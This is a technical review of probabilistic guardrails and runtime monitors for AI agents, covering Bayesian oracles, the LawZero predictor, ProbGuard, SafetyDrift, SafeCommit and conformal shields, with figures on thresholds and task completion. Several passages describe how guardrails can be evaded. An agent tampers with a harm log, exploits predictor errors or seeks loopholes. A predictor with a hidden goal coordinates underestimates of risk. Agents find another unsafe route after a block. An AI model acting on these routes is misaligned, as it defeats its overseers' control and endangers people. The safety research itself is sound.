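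Another problem arises if the agent can interfere with the record of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in whether "harm" means any collision or only a collision that appears in the log. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative posteriors don't change. If the log ever fails to record a collision, the evidence favors the second theory, and a guardrail that relied on that theory would not block unrecorded collisions.

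The plausible set offers some protection. If α is small enough, both theories are in the set as long as the log has not failed. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the first attempt to tamper will be blocked, because the guardrail uses the highest estimate in the set. An averaging guardrail would count the first theory's estimate only in proportion to that theory's weight. But the protection covers only the first failure. If the log breaks by accident, the correct theory can drop out of the set, and the guardrail would then ignore its estimate.

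The remaining problems are computational. A real system would have to estimate the posteriors with a neural network, search for a cautious theory while the agent waits, and interpret a definition of harm written in ordinary language. The estimates would contain errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of the paper's authors agrees that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part, and describes the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

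### A predictor that serves as a guardrail

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build the missing predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior probability of natural-language statements, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the network for the effects its answers have on the world.

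The guardrail in this proposal doesn't compare the probability of harm with a fixed limit. It asks the predictor for two probabilities, that of harm if the system releases an answer and that of harm if it withholds the answer. It then computes the increase in log-odds,

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the probability of harm after release and p₀ the probability after withholding. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

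The increase in log-odds measures how much the answer adds to the danger. If harm has a probability of 0.06 whatever the system does, an absolute limit of 0.05 would block every answer, even harmless ones, but the increase in log-odds would be zero. But this measure can give equal weight to very different increases in the probability of harm. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the odds, and so does going from 0.2 to 0.33, although the second step adds over a hundred times as much probability. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would want an absolute limit as well. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which the paper acknowledges is not always true. For the robot at the leaking gas valve, such a guardrail would need a different default.

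The guardrail uses a single estimate from the predictor, which approximates an average over theories. It doesn't search for the most cautious plausible theory, so it has the same problem as the committee. In the example with five theories, theory 4 gives a harm probability of 0.40 but has a posterior of only 0.04, so it adds 0.016 to the average. But this guardrail is much easier to compute and will block far fewer harmless actions.

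### Confidence that the posterior does not share

Two definitions in the 2026 paper specify how accurate the predictor has to be. A *confidence classifier* uses two thresholds to classify a probability as "true" if it is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise.

*Epistemic caution* then limits how often the predictor is more confident than the exact posterior justifies. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the exact posterior is above ρ, or a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, a predictor that puts the probability of harm at 0.02 fails if the exact posterior is 0.06, but not if the posterior is 0.04. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

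To enforce a belief threshold of θ = 0.95 with an imperfect predictor, a designer can permit an action only if the predicted probability of harm is below 0.025. The exact posterior probability of harm is then at most 0.05, except on the questions where the predictor fails.

Bengio and colleagues prove that their predictor will become epistemically cautious. The proof is short because it relies mainly on the assumption that the predictor's answers converge to the exact posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. A failure requires an answer to differ from the posterior by more than ρ/2, so failures must become rare.

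Even if the assumption holds, rare failures can matter. The guarantee covers questions in the proportions that arise in use, but an agent looking for loopholes would seek out the exceptions and could make them common. Epistemic caution also compares the predictor only with the posterior, not with the world. If a badly wrong prior makes the posterior overconfident, a predictor that matches that posterior exactly will still satisfy epistemic caution.

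### Whether accuracy brings safety

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The argument addresses only the danger that training might produce a predictor with a hidden goal. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate risk on many separate occasions in a coordinated way. Training penalizes each underestimate as an error, so training for accuracy also discourages this kind of deception.

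The paper's main theorem gives the argument a formal shape. Group all possible predictors by how large their training error is. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's initial settings are random, and let K be the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ K × R

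If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions. The bound is useful only if K and R are small, and nobody can currently compute either.

For R, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and independence is a very optimistic assumption for a neural network. One flaw, such as a tendency to treat friendly messages as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the fraction could then be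 as high as one in a hundred. According to an appendix, dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors align with changes that hardly affect the training error.

The argument for a small K is that training contains no signal about the consequences of the predictor's answers, so it does not directly favor dangerous predictors. This seems right, and it is an advantage over systems that learn from their users' approval. But training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

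The theorem also doesn't show that a perfect predictor behind this guardrail would be safe, so the paper must assume this separately. Answers that each pass the guardrail can together do great harm. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, 50 answers can raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.13. A risk budget for the whole run would address this, but the paper leaves its design to future work. The paper also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It specifies what the program that labels the training data must achieve, but not how to build that program, and it reports no experiments.

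The claim that there is no trade-off therefore applies, at most, to hidden goals in the predictor. In the exploding bandit, the averaging guardrail had no goals and used the exact posterior, the most accurate predictor possible given the prior and the data. It still let the agent die frequently when C was large and gave up reward when C was small. Better predictions can reduce the number of useful actions that a strict limit blocks, but someone still has to choose the limit and accept the remaining loss.

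## ProbGuard: what each threshold costs in completed tasks

The guardrails in the exploding bandit calculated exact posteriors over 1,024 theories, which nobody can do for a language-model agent in a kitchen. It takes less computation to record how the agent behaves, learn a single model from the recordings and calculate the risk from that model. Wang and Sun (2025) built a monitor of this kind in *Pro2Guard* and renamed it ProbGuard for the ASE 2026 conference on software engineering. They counted accidents and finished tasks at several thresholds, so their results show how many fewer tasks the agent finishes when θ is stricter.

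### From recorded runs to a probability of staying safe

The method has four steps.

1. Run the agent many times on sampled tasks and record a trace of each run.
2. Describe every situation in the traces by a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. Two facts, whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on, give four abstract states.
3. Count how often each abstract state follows each other one, add a small constant to the count of every transition that could really happen, and turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain.
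4. While the agent works, find its current abstract state and calculate the probability that it will finish without reaching an unsafe one. If this is below θ, intervene.

Without the constant in step 3, a transition that never occurred in the traces would get a probability of zero. With a constant of 1, if the agent left a state 30 times and the state has four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 0.03.

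The model checker PRISM takes about 430 milliseconds to do the calculation in step 4. The chain doesn't change during a run, so the monitor can store the answer for each state in advance, and each check then takes between 5 and 28 milliseconds. The limits in the 2025 paper are probabilities of harm, so a limit of 0.1 corresponds to θ = 0.9.

In the microwave example, the agent's probability of staying safe starts at 0.96 and drops to 0.66 once the fork is inside. At θ = 0.95, the monitor lets the agent begin and intervenes as soon as the fork goes in, two steps before the unsafe state.

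In the ASE version's stove example, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, so the monitor intervenes at θ = 0.9. If the model is right, 86 of every 100 runs that reach this point would have ended safely anyway, so halting stops about six harmless runs for every accident it prevents.

The monitor treats the current abstract state as known, so its probability covers only uncertainty about the future, as in PCTL. Suppose a blurred camera image leaves a 20 percent chance that the fork is already in the microwave. If the monitor records "fork outside", it computes a 0.96 probability of staying safe and lets the agent continue at θ = 0.95. If the fork is inside, that probability is only 0.66. Weighting both cases by their likelihood gives a belief β of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.90, so the belief threshold rule would not let the agent continue.

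The chain also does not account for the agent's next action. An agent reaching in to remove the fork and one about to press the start button are in the same abstract state, so both get a probability of 0.66.

### Household tasks at four thresholds

In the household experiment, Wang and Sun tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on simulated tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards. They compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, and with no monitor. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the third.

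| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0.68 |
| ProbGuard, halts at θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.60 |
| ProbGuard, halts at θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.52 |
| ProbGuard, halts at θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 0.26 |
| ProbGuard, halts at θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.25 |
| ProbGuard, warns at θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.29 |
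| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% | 0.33 |

Raising the threshold θ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes three quarters of the unsafe outcomes and half of the completed tasks, which halves the number of unsafe outcomes per completed task. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 halves both unsafe outcomes and completed tasks, so their ratio hardly changes. An operator could get almost the same result by keeping θ at 0.7 and refusing a random half of the tasks.

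Whether halting at 0.9 is better than halting at 0.7 depends on how bad an unsafe outcome is. Suppose it is r times as bad as a completed task is good, and an unfinished task is worth nothing. Halting at 0.9 avoids 2.60 more unsafe outcomes per hundred tasks but gives up 9.89 completed tasks, so it is better only if r is above 3.8. If r is above 4.0, the agent does more harm than good even at θ = 0.9, and the operator should switch it off. Among the halting settings, θ = 0.7 is best for r from 1.3 to 3.8. The threshold formula for a single act gives θ = 0.9 when a loss is nine times the gain, far outside the range where this agent is worth running.

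These comparisons are rough, because a run can complete its task and still pass through an unsafe state. Some instructions, such as heating a fork in the microwave, are inherently hazardous, so preventing their completion is no loss. A better measure would be the share of tasks completed safely. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports safe completion separately for *DESPITE*, its benchmark of 12,279 robot planning tasks. Among the models that completed over 90 percent of the tasks, only 48 to 81 percent of the completed plans were safe.

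Wang and Sun's figures imply that with warnings at θ = 0.9, at least 47.74 − 14.07 = 33.67 percent of runs completed the task safely. Halting at 0.7 or 0.9 had a lower rate of safe completion, even if every completed run was safe.

In this comparison, AgentSpec halves the unsafe outcomes without reducing completion, and beats halting at θ = 0.3 or 0.5 on both measures. Its rules stop a particular violation when it is about to happen, so they interrupt fewer harmless runs. But somebody has to write the rules, whereas ProbGuard needs only a description of the unsafe states. Where good rules exist, the probability threshold may matter little. *NEXUS* (2026) combines fixed rules with a risk score, and changing the score's thresholds did not change how many unsafe plans it caught, because the rules already caught them.

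### Halting, blocking or warning

When ProbGuard warns the agent instead of halting it, it tells the language model which state it is in and why that state is risky, and asks it to reconsider. At θ = 0.9, this gave more than four times as many completed tasks as halting, but also more than five times as many unsafe outcomes. (The paper's abstract mentions 80.4 percent task completion for this setting, which is relative to the unmonitored agent. The agent completed 47.74 percent of all tasks.)

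Warning at 0.9 still led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. An operator who can tolerate an unsafe outcome in one run in seven should therefore prefer an early warning to a late halt. Warnings aren't enough for an operator who can tolerate only one in twenty, because this model too often continued after a warning.

It is often better to block a single action and let the run continue. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this with formally verified rules for the calls an agent makes to outside tools. On the τ²-bench benchmark, agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the guard, 68.9 percent when it simply refused forbidden calls and 70.9 percent when it also explained the refusal. The completion rate with explanations was not significantly different from the rate without the guard, and no forbidden call went through in either guarded condition. *ToolSafe* (2026)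 also found that stopping the agent at the first sign of an attack reduced the completion of legitimate tasks, while feedback helped to preserve it. But feedback can discourage an agent too much. In the tests in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), ToolSafe often suppressed attacks but also kept the agent from completing the legitimate task.

The best threshold also depends on the intervention. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a programming agent will fail. At its strictest alarm setting, it caught 11.3 percent of failures and gave no false alarms, which suits automatic resets. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 85.2 percent, and 86.4 percent of its alarms were correct, which is good enough for alerting a person. A household monitor could warn the agent when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.9 and halt it only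 below 0.7.

This combination would need its own test, because the chain describes an uninterrupted agent. After a warning, the agent may behave differently from the recorded runs, and not always better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a guard blocks the direct one.

Newer models may also make better use of a guard. In the simulated robot tasks of *LEASH* (2026), adding the guard reduced the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs that caused a hazard from 11.2 percent to zero and raised its rate of safe success from 79.0 to 80.8 percent. For GPT-6 Luna, hazards fell from 61.2 to 12.7 percent and safe successes rose from 23.2 to 51.1 percent. Guards therefore do not always reduce task completion as sharply as they did for GPT-4o-mini.

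### Early warnings on the road

The driving experiment used Apollo 9.0, an open-source driving platform, in seven scenarios that led to a collision or a breach of traffic law. Wang and Sun measured how long before the collision or breach the probability of staying safe fell below θ. The ASE version also reports how often the monitor raised an alarm on safe traces.

| θ | Scenarios with a warning | Median warning time | Longest warning time | False alarms on safe traces |
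|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 1.76 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 15.84 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At θ = 0.7 (the bottom row), the monitor predicts every violation but also raises an alarm on every safe trace, so its alarms don't help distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.5, an alarm is slightly informative. If one drive in ten ended in a violation, about 13 percent of alarms would be correct, compared with 10 percent of random alarms. At θ = 0.3, there are no false alarms, but the only warning comes a third of a second before a collision, too late for most drivers to react.

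In one scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic, the chain gives the car a 0.58 probability of avoiding a collision if it is moving and nothing with priority is ahead, 0.53 if it has almost stopped, and 0.43 if an oncoming vehicle with the right of way is ahead. All three are below 0.7, so at that threshold the monitor flags all three situations. At 0.5, it flags only the one with the oncoming vehicle.

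The probabilities are this low partly because the researchers chose scenarios already known to produce violations. Crashes are common in the traces, so the chain has learned a high prior probability of a crash. On an ordinary road, it would greatly overestimate the danger.

### What thirty traces can support

Wang and Sun learned each chain from 30 traces. They proved that, with enough traces, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one, except with a small probability δ. By their figures, this requires between 185 and about 100,000 traces, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains in the experiments.

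The number of recorded transitions required grows quickly because the chain must be accurate at every state. In a worked example with ten states, the designers want an error of at most 0.05 with 99 percent confidence. One state has 400 recorded outgoing transitions but would need about 1,087. Halving the allowed error would roughly quadruple that number.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the calculated probability of finishing safely. Suppose that at each step an agent has an accident with probability 0.01, finishes with probability 0.03 and otherwise continues. It then finishes safely with probability 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If the estimates from the traces are 0.02 for both, the calculated probability is 0.5. Errors of 0.01 in two transition probabilities have caused an error of 0.25, which would change the verdict at any threshold between 0.5 and 0.75.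 The theorem in the ASE version accounts for this by multiplying the largest transition error by a factor calculated from the chain.

For the stove, the monitor compared a calculated safety probability of 0.86 with the threshold of 0.9. Suppose all 30 traces had passed through that state and 26 had ended safely, which is about 0.87. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability would run from 0.70 to 0.95, so the state could be safe enough for the rule to permit, or considerably more dangerous than the monitor calculated. Even 30 accident-free traces would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of staying safe is at least about 0.905. Showing with the same confidence that a state meets θ = 0.99 would take 299 accident-free traces.

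The designer could make the rule more cautious by requiring the lower end of the interval to reach θ. But with 30 traces, this would block almost everything at θ = 0.9, and the household agent was already completing only a tenth of its tasks. Using more traces would be a better remedy, and they are easy to generate in a simulator.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors caused by a coarse abstraction, which more data cannot fix. The theorem assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Suppose the state "fork in the microwave, microwave off" arises equally often when the agent is tidying up, with a 2 percent risk, and when it is preparing to heat food, with a 66 percent risk. With unlimited data, the chain would converge to the average risk of 34 percent, which is wrong for both tasks. At θ = 0.9 the monitor would stop the agent from tidying up, and at θ = 0.5 it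 would let the agent heat the fork. Adding the task to the state would separate the two cases, but the traces would then have to cover more states.

### Thresholds in other monitors

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested the Markov assumption directly, using 357 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks. It classified each moment in a run by the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. These three properties determined five levels of risk, the highest being a violation, such as sending data outside after reading confidential files.

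A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3 percent of the time. Adding the previous level raised accuracy to 81.6 percent, and a statistical test firmly rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Accuracy also rose with more data, from an average of 65.6 percent with 35 traces, about the number Wang and Sun used, to around 74 percent with roughly 200, where it levelled off.

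Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain has no state for a finished task, and every level has some chance of leading to a higher one. Given unlimited time, a violation is therefore certain from every state, and any θ above zero would stop the agent at the start. ProbGuard avoids this by including a final state, while Dhodapkar and Pishori limit the number of steps ahead. On communication tasks, an agent that has reached the second of the five levels has a 0.85 probability of committing a violation within five steps, compared with less than 0.05 from any state on technical tasks.

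ProbGuard varied the limit on the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.95. The monitor did best with a limit of around 0.4 to 0.5 (θ between 0.5 and 0.6), where it caught over 90 percent of violations and flagged fewer than 15 percent of safe runs. In the main test, on 72 runs, it caught 94.7 percent of violations and flagged 11.8 percent of safe runs, and did much better than a language model that judged each step.

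However, a much simpler rule does about as well. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, and none from the other two categories, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97 percent) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). The Markov chain therefore seems to add little to knowing the task's category. This may also explain why a version of the monitor that remembered the previous level did no better, although it predicted the next level more accurately.

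A threshold that works on one set of tasks may not work on another. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate risk from an agent's history and used SafetyDrift runs to set its alarm thresholds. With those thresholds, it flagged 3.7 percent of safe runs among other SafetyDrift runs, but between 9.8 and 29.4 percent of safe runs on three other benchmarks. In a live test with GPT-5.1, however, the guard raised the number of dangerous cases that ended safely from 9 to 35 out of 48, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 49 to 47 out of 52.

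Changing the threshold trades missed accidents against false alarms, but better evidence can reduce both. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a small model solving mathematics problems, and set each alarm threshold to allow a chosen rate of false alarms. At a false alarm rate of about 30 percent, monitors that used a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions, while those that used the solver's own word probabilities caught about half.

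## SafeCommit and conformal shields: narrowing the possibilities before acting

Under the belief threshold rule, an agent may act although it can't rule out harm, as long as the harmful possibilities are improbable enough in total. A stricter rule works in two steps. The agent first discards some possibilities, with a total probability of at most α, and may then act only if the action is safe in every possibility that remains. With α = 0 it can discard nothing that has positive probability, so it must know that the action is safe. (The guardrail in the exploding bandit also kept a plausible set, but of theories, and it tolerated some risk under each.)

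Suppose a robot considers four things that might be behind a door.

| Behind the door | Probability | Safe to enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | Yes |
| A person | 0.04 | No |
| A chair | 0.03 | Yes |
| A cardboard box | 0.03 | Yes |

The robot's belief that it can enter safely is 0.96, so a threshold of 0.95 permits entry. Now suppose the robot can discard possibilities with a total probability of at most α = 0.05, starting with the least probable. It can discard the chair or the box, but not both, because together they have probability 0.06. The person stays in the set, so the robot must stay outside.

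If the robot had discarded the possibility of a person instead, it could have entered. Whenever belief in safety is at least 1 − α, the unsafe possibilities have a total probability of at most α, so the agent can discard exactly those and act. The two rules therefore differ only if the agent chooses the set without considering the action. Simeone proves a general version of this for agents that want a result they can guarantee with high probability. Any set that is probable enough gives a valid guarantee, but the agent may have to consider its actions when choosing the set to get the best guarantee.

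A set fixed in advance is strict, but it lets an agent combine conditions safely. If the room is empty and the floor is dry in every remaining possibility, then both conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Separate thresholds don't guarantee this. In the lottery with a hundred tickets, an agent with α = 0.05 can rule out a win for only five tickets, and the probability that all five lose is 0.95.

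### Checking an old memory before acting on it

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to language-model agents that act on stored memories. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a completion note. The agent's memory contains a directory for the files and an address for the note, but both may be wrong. Someone may have since turned the directory into a link to shared results, and an attacker may have planted the address.

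They call each such possibility a world. Their controller sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows.

1. It lists possible worlds, using the agent's memories, recent observations, tool results and permissions.
2. It removes worlds that contradict hard evidence, such as a world that requires an impossible date.
3. It gives each remaining world a score for how badly it fits the evidence, and discards those with a score above a cut-off.
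4. If an action is safe in every world that is left, the action gets a certificate and the agent may perform it.
5. If no action gets a certificate, the controller makes a further observation, called a probe, and repeats the process.

The cut-off comes from past cases in which the true world is known. The controller scores the true world in each case and sets the cut-off so that about 95 percent of these scores fall at or below it. With 2,000 cases and α = 0.05, it is the 1,901st smallest score. This technique is called conformal prediction. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, roughly meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. The true world then survives the cut with probability at least 0.95. A certified action is safe in every surviving world, so it can be unsafe only if the true world did not survive:

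P(the agent performs an unsafe action) ≤ α

The designer doesn't have to choose a prior for this, which avoids many difficulties. But the list in the first step may not contain the true world. If that happens with probability m, the bound rises to α + m.

When no action has a certificate, the controller chooses a probe. For each action, it adds up the weights of the worlds in which the action is unsafe, and calculates how much each probe would reduce that total on average. It picks the probe with the largest reduction relative to the resources it uses. Suppose one world, with weight 0.3, blocks the deletion, and another, with weight 0.1, blocks the message. Checking the directory would rule out the first world with probability 0.7, an expected reduction of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Looking up the address would rule out the second with probability 0.9, an expected reduction of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If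 both probes use the same resources, the controller checks the directory first. A probe that reveals a lot about the files' contents but doesn't affect whether any action is safe has a value of zero.

If no probe is worth running, or the budget for probes runs out, the controller falls back to waiting for evidence that will arrive later, handing the decision to a person, or refusing.

### What the probes contributed

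Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator without a language model. Each episode had three to six worlds, three possible actions, and memories that were out of date, contradictory, planted by an attacker or based on expired permissions. They set α = 0.05, allowed up to two probes, and averaged over ten repetitions with 4,000 test episodes each.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks | Probes per episode |
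|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Fall back if the evidence conflicts | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Probe one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Without probes, the certificate made the agent safe mostly by stopping it from acting. Allowing one probe raised completion from 44.7 to 95.1 percent and hardly changed the rate of unsafe actions. A random probe brought unsafe actions below 5 percent even without a certificate, which shows that much of the improvement comes simply from probing. SafeCommit's choice of probe mattered most when memories contradicted each other. In those cases its unsafe-action rate was 1.2 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the random probe.

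Tightening the limit α from 0.10 to 0.01 reduced unsafe actions from 4.8 to 0.6 percent and raised completion from 95.2 to 99.4 percent, while the average number of probes rose only from 0.50 to 0.68. With ProbGuard, by contrast, a stricter threshold for halting sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. The results differ because an agent in this simulator can settle almost any doubt with a probe that takes little effort and is never wrong. Few real checks are that good, so these figures are closer to an upper bound on what probing can achieve than to a forecast.

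The limit α, like a bound on whole runs, also counts episodes in which the agent does nothing, so it is a weaker guarantee than a threshold of 1 − α. Without probes, the agent acted in 47.2 percent of episodes and acted unsafely in 2.5 percent of all episodes, so about 5.3 percent of its actions were unsafe. It stayed within its limit of 5 percent of episodes but would have failed a success-rate constraint of 0.95.

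The simulator's main results also depend on the list of worlds always containing the true one. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list in about 10 percent of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent, because a harmful action could appear right in every remaining world. A probe that only distinguishes between listed worlds cannot correct this. This is probably the weakest point for a real agent, since the most dangerous possibility may be one that nobody thought to include.

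### Conformal shields for uncertain perception

An agent that relies on a camera image can be as uncertain as one that relies on an old memory. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study a vehicle that follows the centerline of an airport taxiway. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the vehicle's distance from the line (one of five values) and its heading (one of three), which gives 15 possible states.

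They first build a shield for a vehicle that sees its state perfectly. For each state, the shield lists the actions after which the vehicle could still keep its risk of failure over the next few steps to at most λ. Failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. They then use 825 labeled images to see how low the network sometimes rates the true state, and set a cut-off as in SafeCommit. For a new image, the network returns every state that passes the cut-off instead of a single best guess. The vehicle may take only actions that the shield permits in all of these states.

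The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α for a new image from the same source as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the risk of the chosen action is at most λ, provided the vehicle's perception is perfect from then on, but they don't prove this. Their calibration images come from random positions on the taxiway, whereas the images a moving vehicle captures depend on its earlier actions. If the shield steers the vehicle into places where the network performs badly, the true state may be missing from the set much more often.

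Even with suitable images, the guarantee holds only on average across images. Suppose nine images in ten are clear and the rest are blurred, and the set contains the true state for 99 percent of the clear images but only 59 percent of the blurred ones. The overall probability that the set contains the true state is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, as required, but after a blurred image the vehicle has little reason to trust the set. The belief threshold rule would take the blur into account as part of the vehicle's information.

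They do prove that if a vehicle has perfect perception and always has a permitted action, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, this bound is 0.41 after five steps and 0.96 after 30, so it soon provides almost no assurance of safety.

In the simulated taxiway, requiring a higher probability that the set included the true state made failures rarer but the sets larger. Often no action was safe in every state in the set, so the vehicle got stuck. At a required probability of 0.95, the vehicle completed its run more often than one that trusted the network's single best guess. At 0.99 and 0.995, it completed fewer runs because it was very likely to get stuck.

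*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) compares this shield with two versions of the belief threshold rule over runs of 20 steps. The first calculates β from all the images so far, using a single estimate of how often the network confuses each pair of states. The second requires the threshold to hold for every error rate consistent with the calibration data, much like requiring it for every prior in a range.

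| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | True state in the set with probability 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal | True state in the set with probability 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Belief threshold, one estimate | θ = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Belief threshold, all plausible error rates | θ = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The plain threshold completed the most runs, probably because it uses information that the conformal shield discards. The shield uses only the latest image and treats every state in its set alike, however improbable. But none of the results is good enough for an aircraft. A failure rate of 47 percent is consistent with θ = 0.95, since an independent risk of 0.05 at each of 20 steps gives a 64 percent chance of at least one failure.

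Scarbro and Mangal also tested an older shield that in effect applies the knowledge rule, because it keeps every possible state, however unlikely. On a version of the taxiway task with data from a real perception system, it got stuck in 91 percent of runs and completed none, while a belief threshold of 0.90 completed 63 percent. Requiring knowledge is more practical when the sensors are good. On a pole-balancing task in which each observation almost identifies the state, both methods completed 98.5 percent of runs.

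### What a second reading buys

The robot at the door, with its original sensor and prior of 0.8, shows what an agent gains by gathering more evidence. At θ = 0.99 it can never enter after one reading, because its belief is at most 0.974. Two "empty" readings have probability

0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.722 + 0.002 = 0.724

and raise its belief to 0.722/0.724, or about 0.997. The second reading therefore raises the chance of acting from zero to 0.724, without any change to the threshold.

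Taking more readings helps further, if the readings are independent and the room doesn't change. After one "empty" and one "occupied" reading, the robot's belief that the room is empty is 0.68, but two more "empty" readings would raise it to 0.995. A robot that may take up to four readings can enter in about 79 percent of runs, which is close to the limit because only 80 percent of the rooms are empty.

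The robot doesn't break the rule by stopping as soon as its belief is high enough. Its belief accounts for every reading, including the unfavorable ones, so the belief is correct whenever the robot stops.

### Why a bare threshold rewards not looking

At θ = 0.95 the incentive is reversed, and a robot designed to enter as often as the rule allows has no reason to take a second reading. After one "empty" reading it may already enter, and a second "empty" reading would not change that. But the second reading will be "occupied" with probability 0.056/0.78, or about 7 percent, in which case the robot's belief would fall to 0.68 and it would no longer be allowed to enter.

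| Policy at θ = 0.95 | Chance of entering | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| Two readings | 0.724 | 0.002 |

Both policies meet the threshold, but the robot that looks twice has a tenth as many collisions. The threshold doesn't reflect this difference, because any belief of 0.95 or higher satisfies it.

A robot that can choose its sensor has an even stranger incentive, which is to choose a flawed sensor over a perfect one. With a perfect sensor, it would enter 80 percent of the time. With a sensor that recognizes every empty room but misses 21 percent of the people, its belief after an "empty" reading would be just over 0.95, so it could enter 84 percent of the time, which is about the most any sensor allows under this rule. It would also have a collision in 4.2 percent of runs.

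Operations researchers described the underlying problem decades ago. In chance-constrained programming, a planner looks for the best plan among those that break a constraint with at most a given probability. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information has a negative expected value and perfect information has an even lower one, so by this measure the planner is better off without the information. Charnes and Cooper disputed Blau's account of the dilemma in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. More than a decade after Blau's paper, Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* to show that the value of information was still hard to explain within this framework.

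Free information can't have a negative expected value for an agent that only maximizes expected value, because the agent could always ignore it. Under a threshold, the agent can't ignore what it learns. The limit on harm is also a constraint, not part of what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by reducing the risk below the limit.

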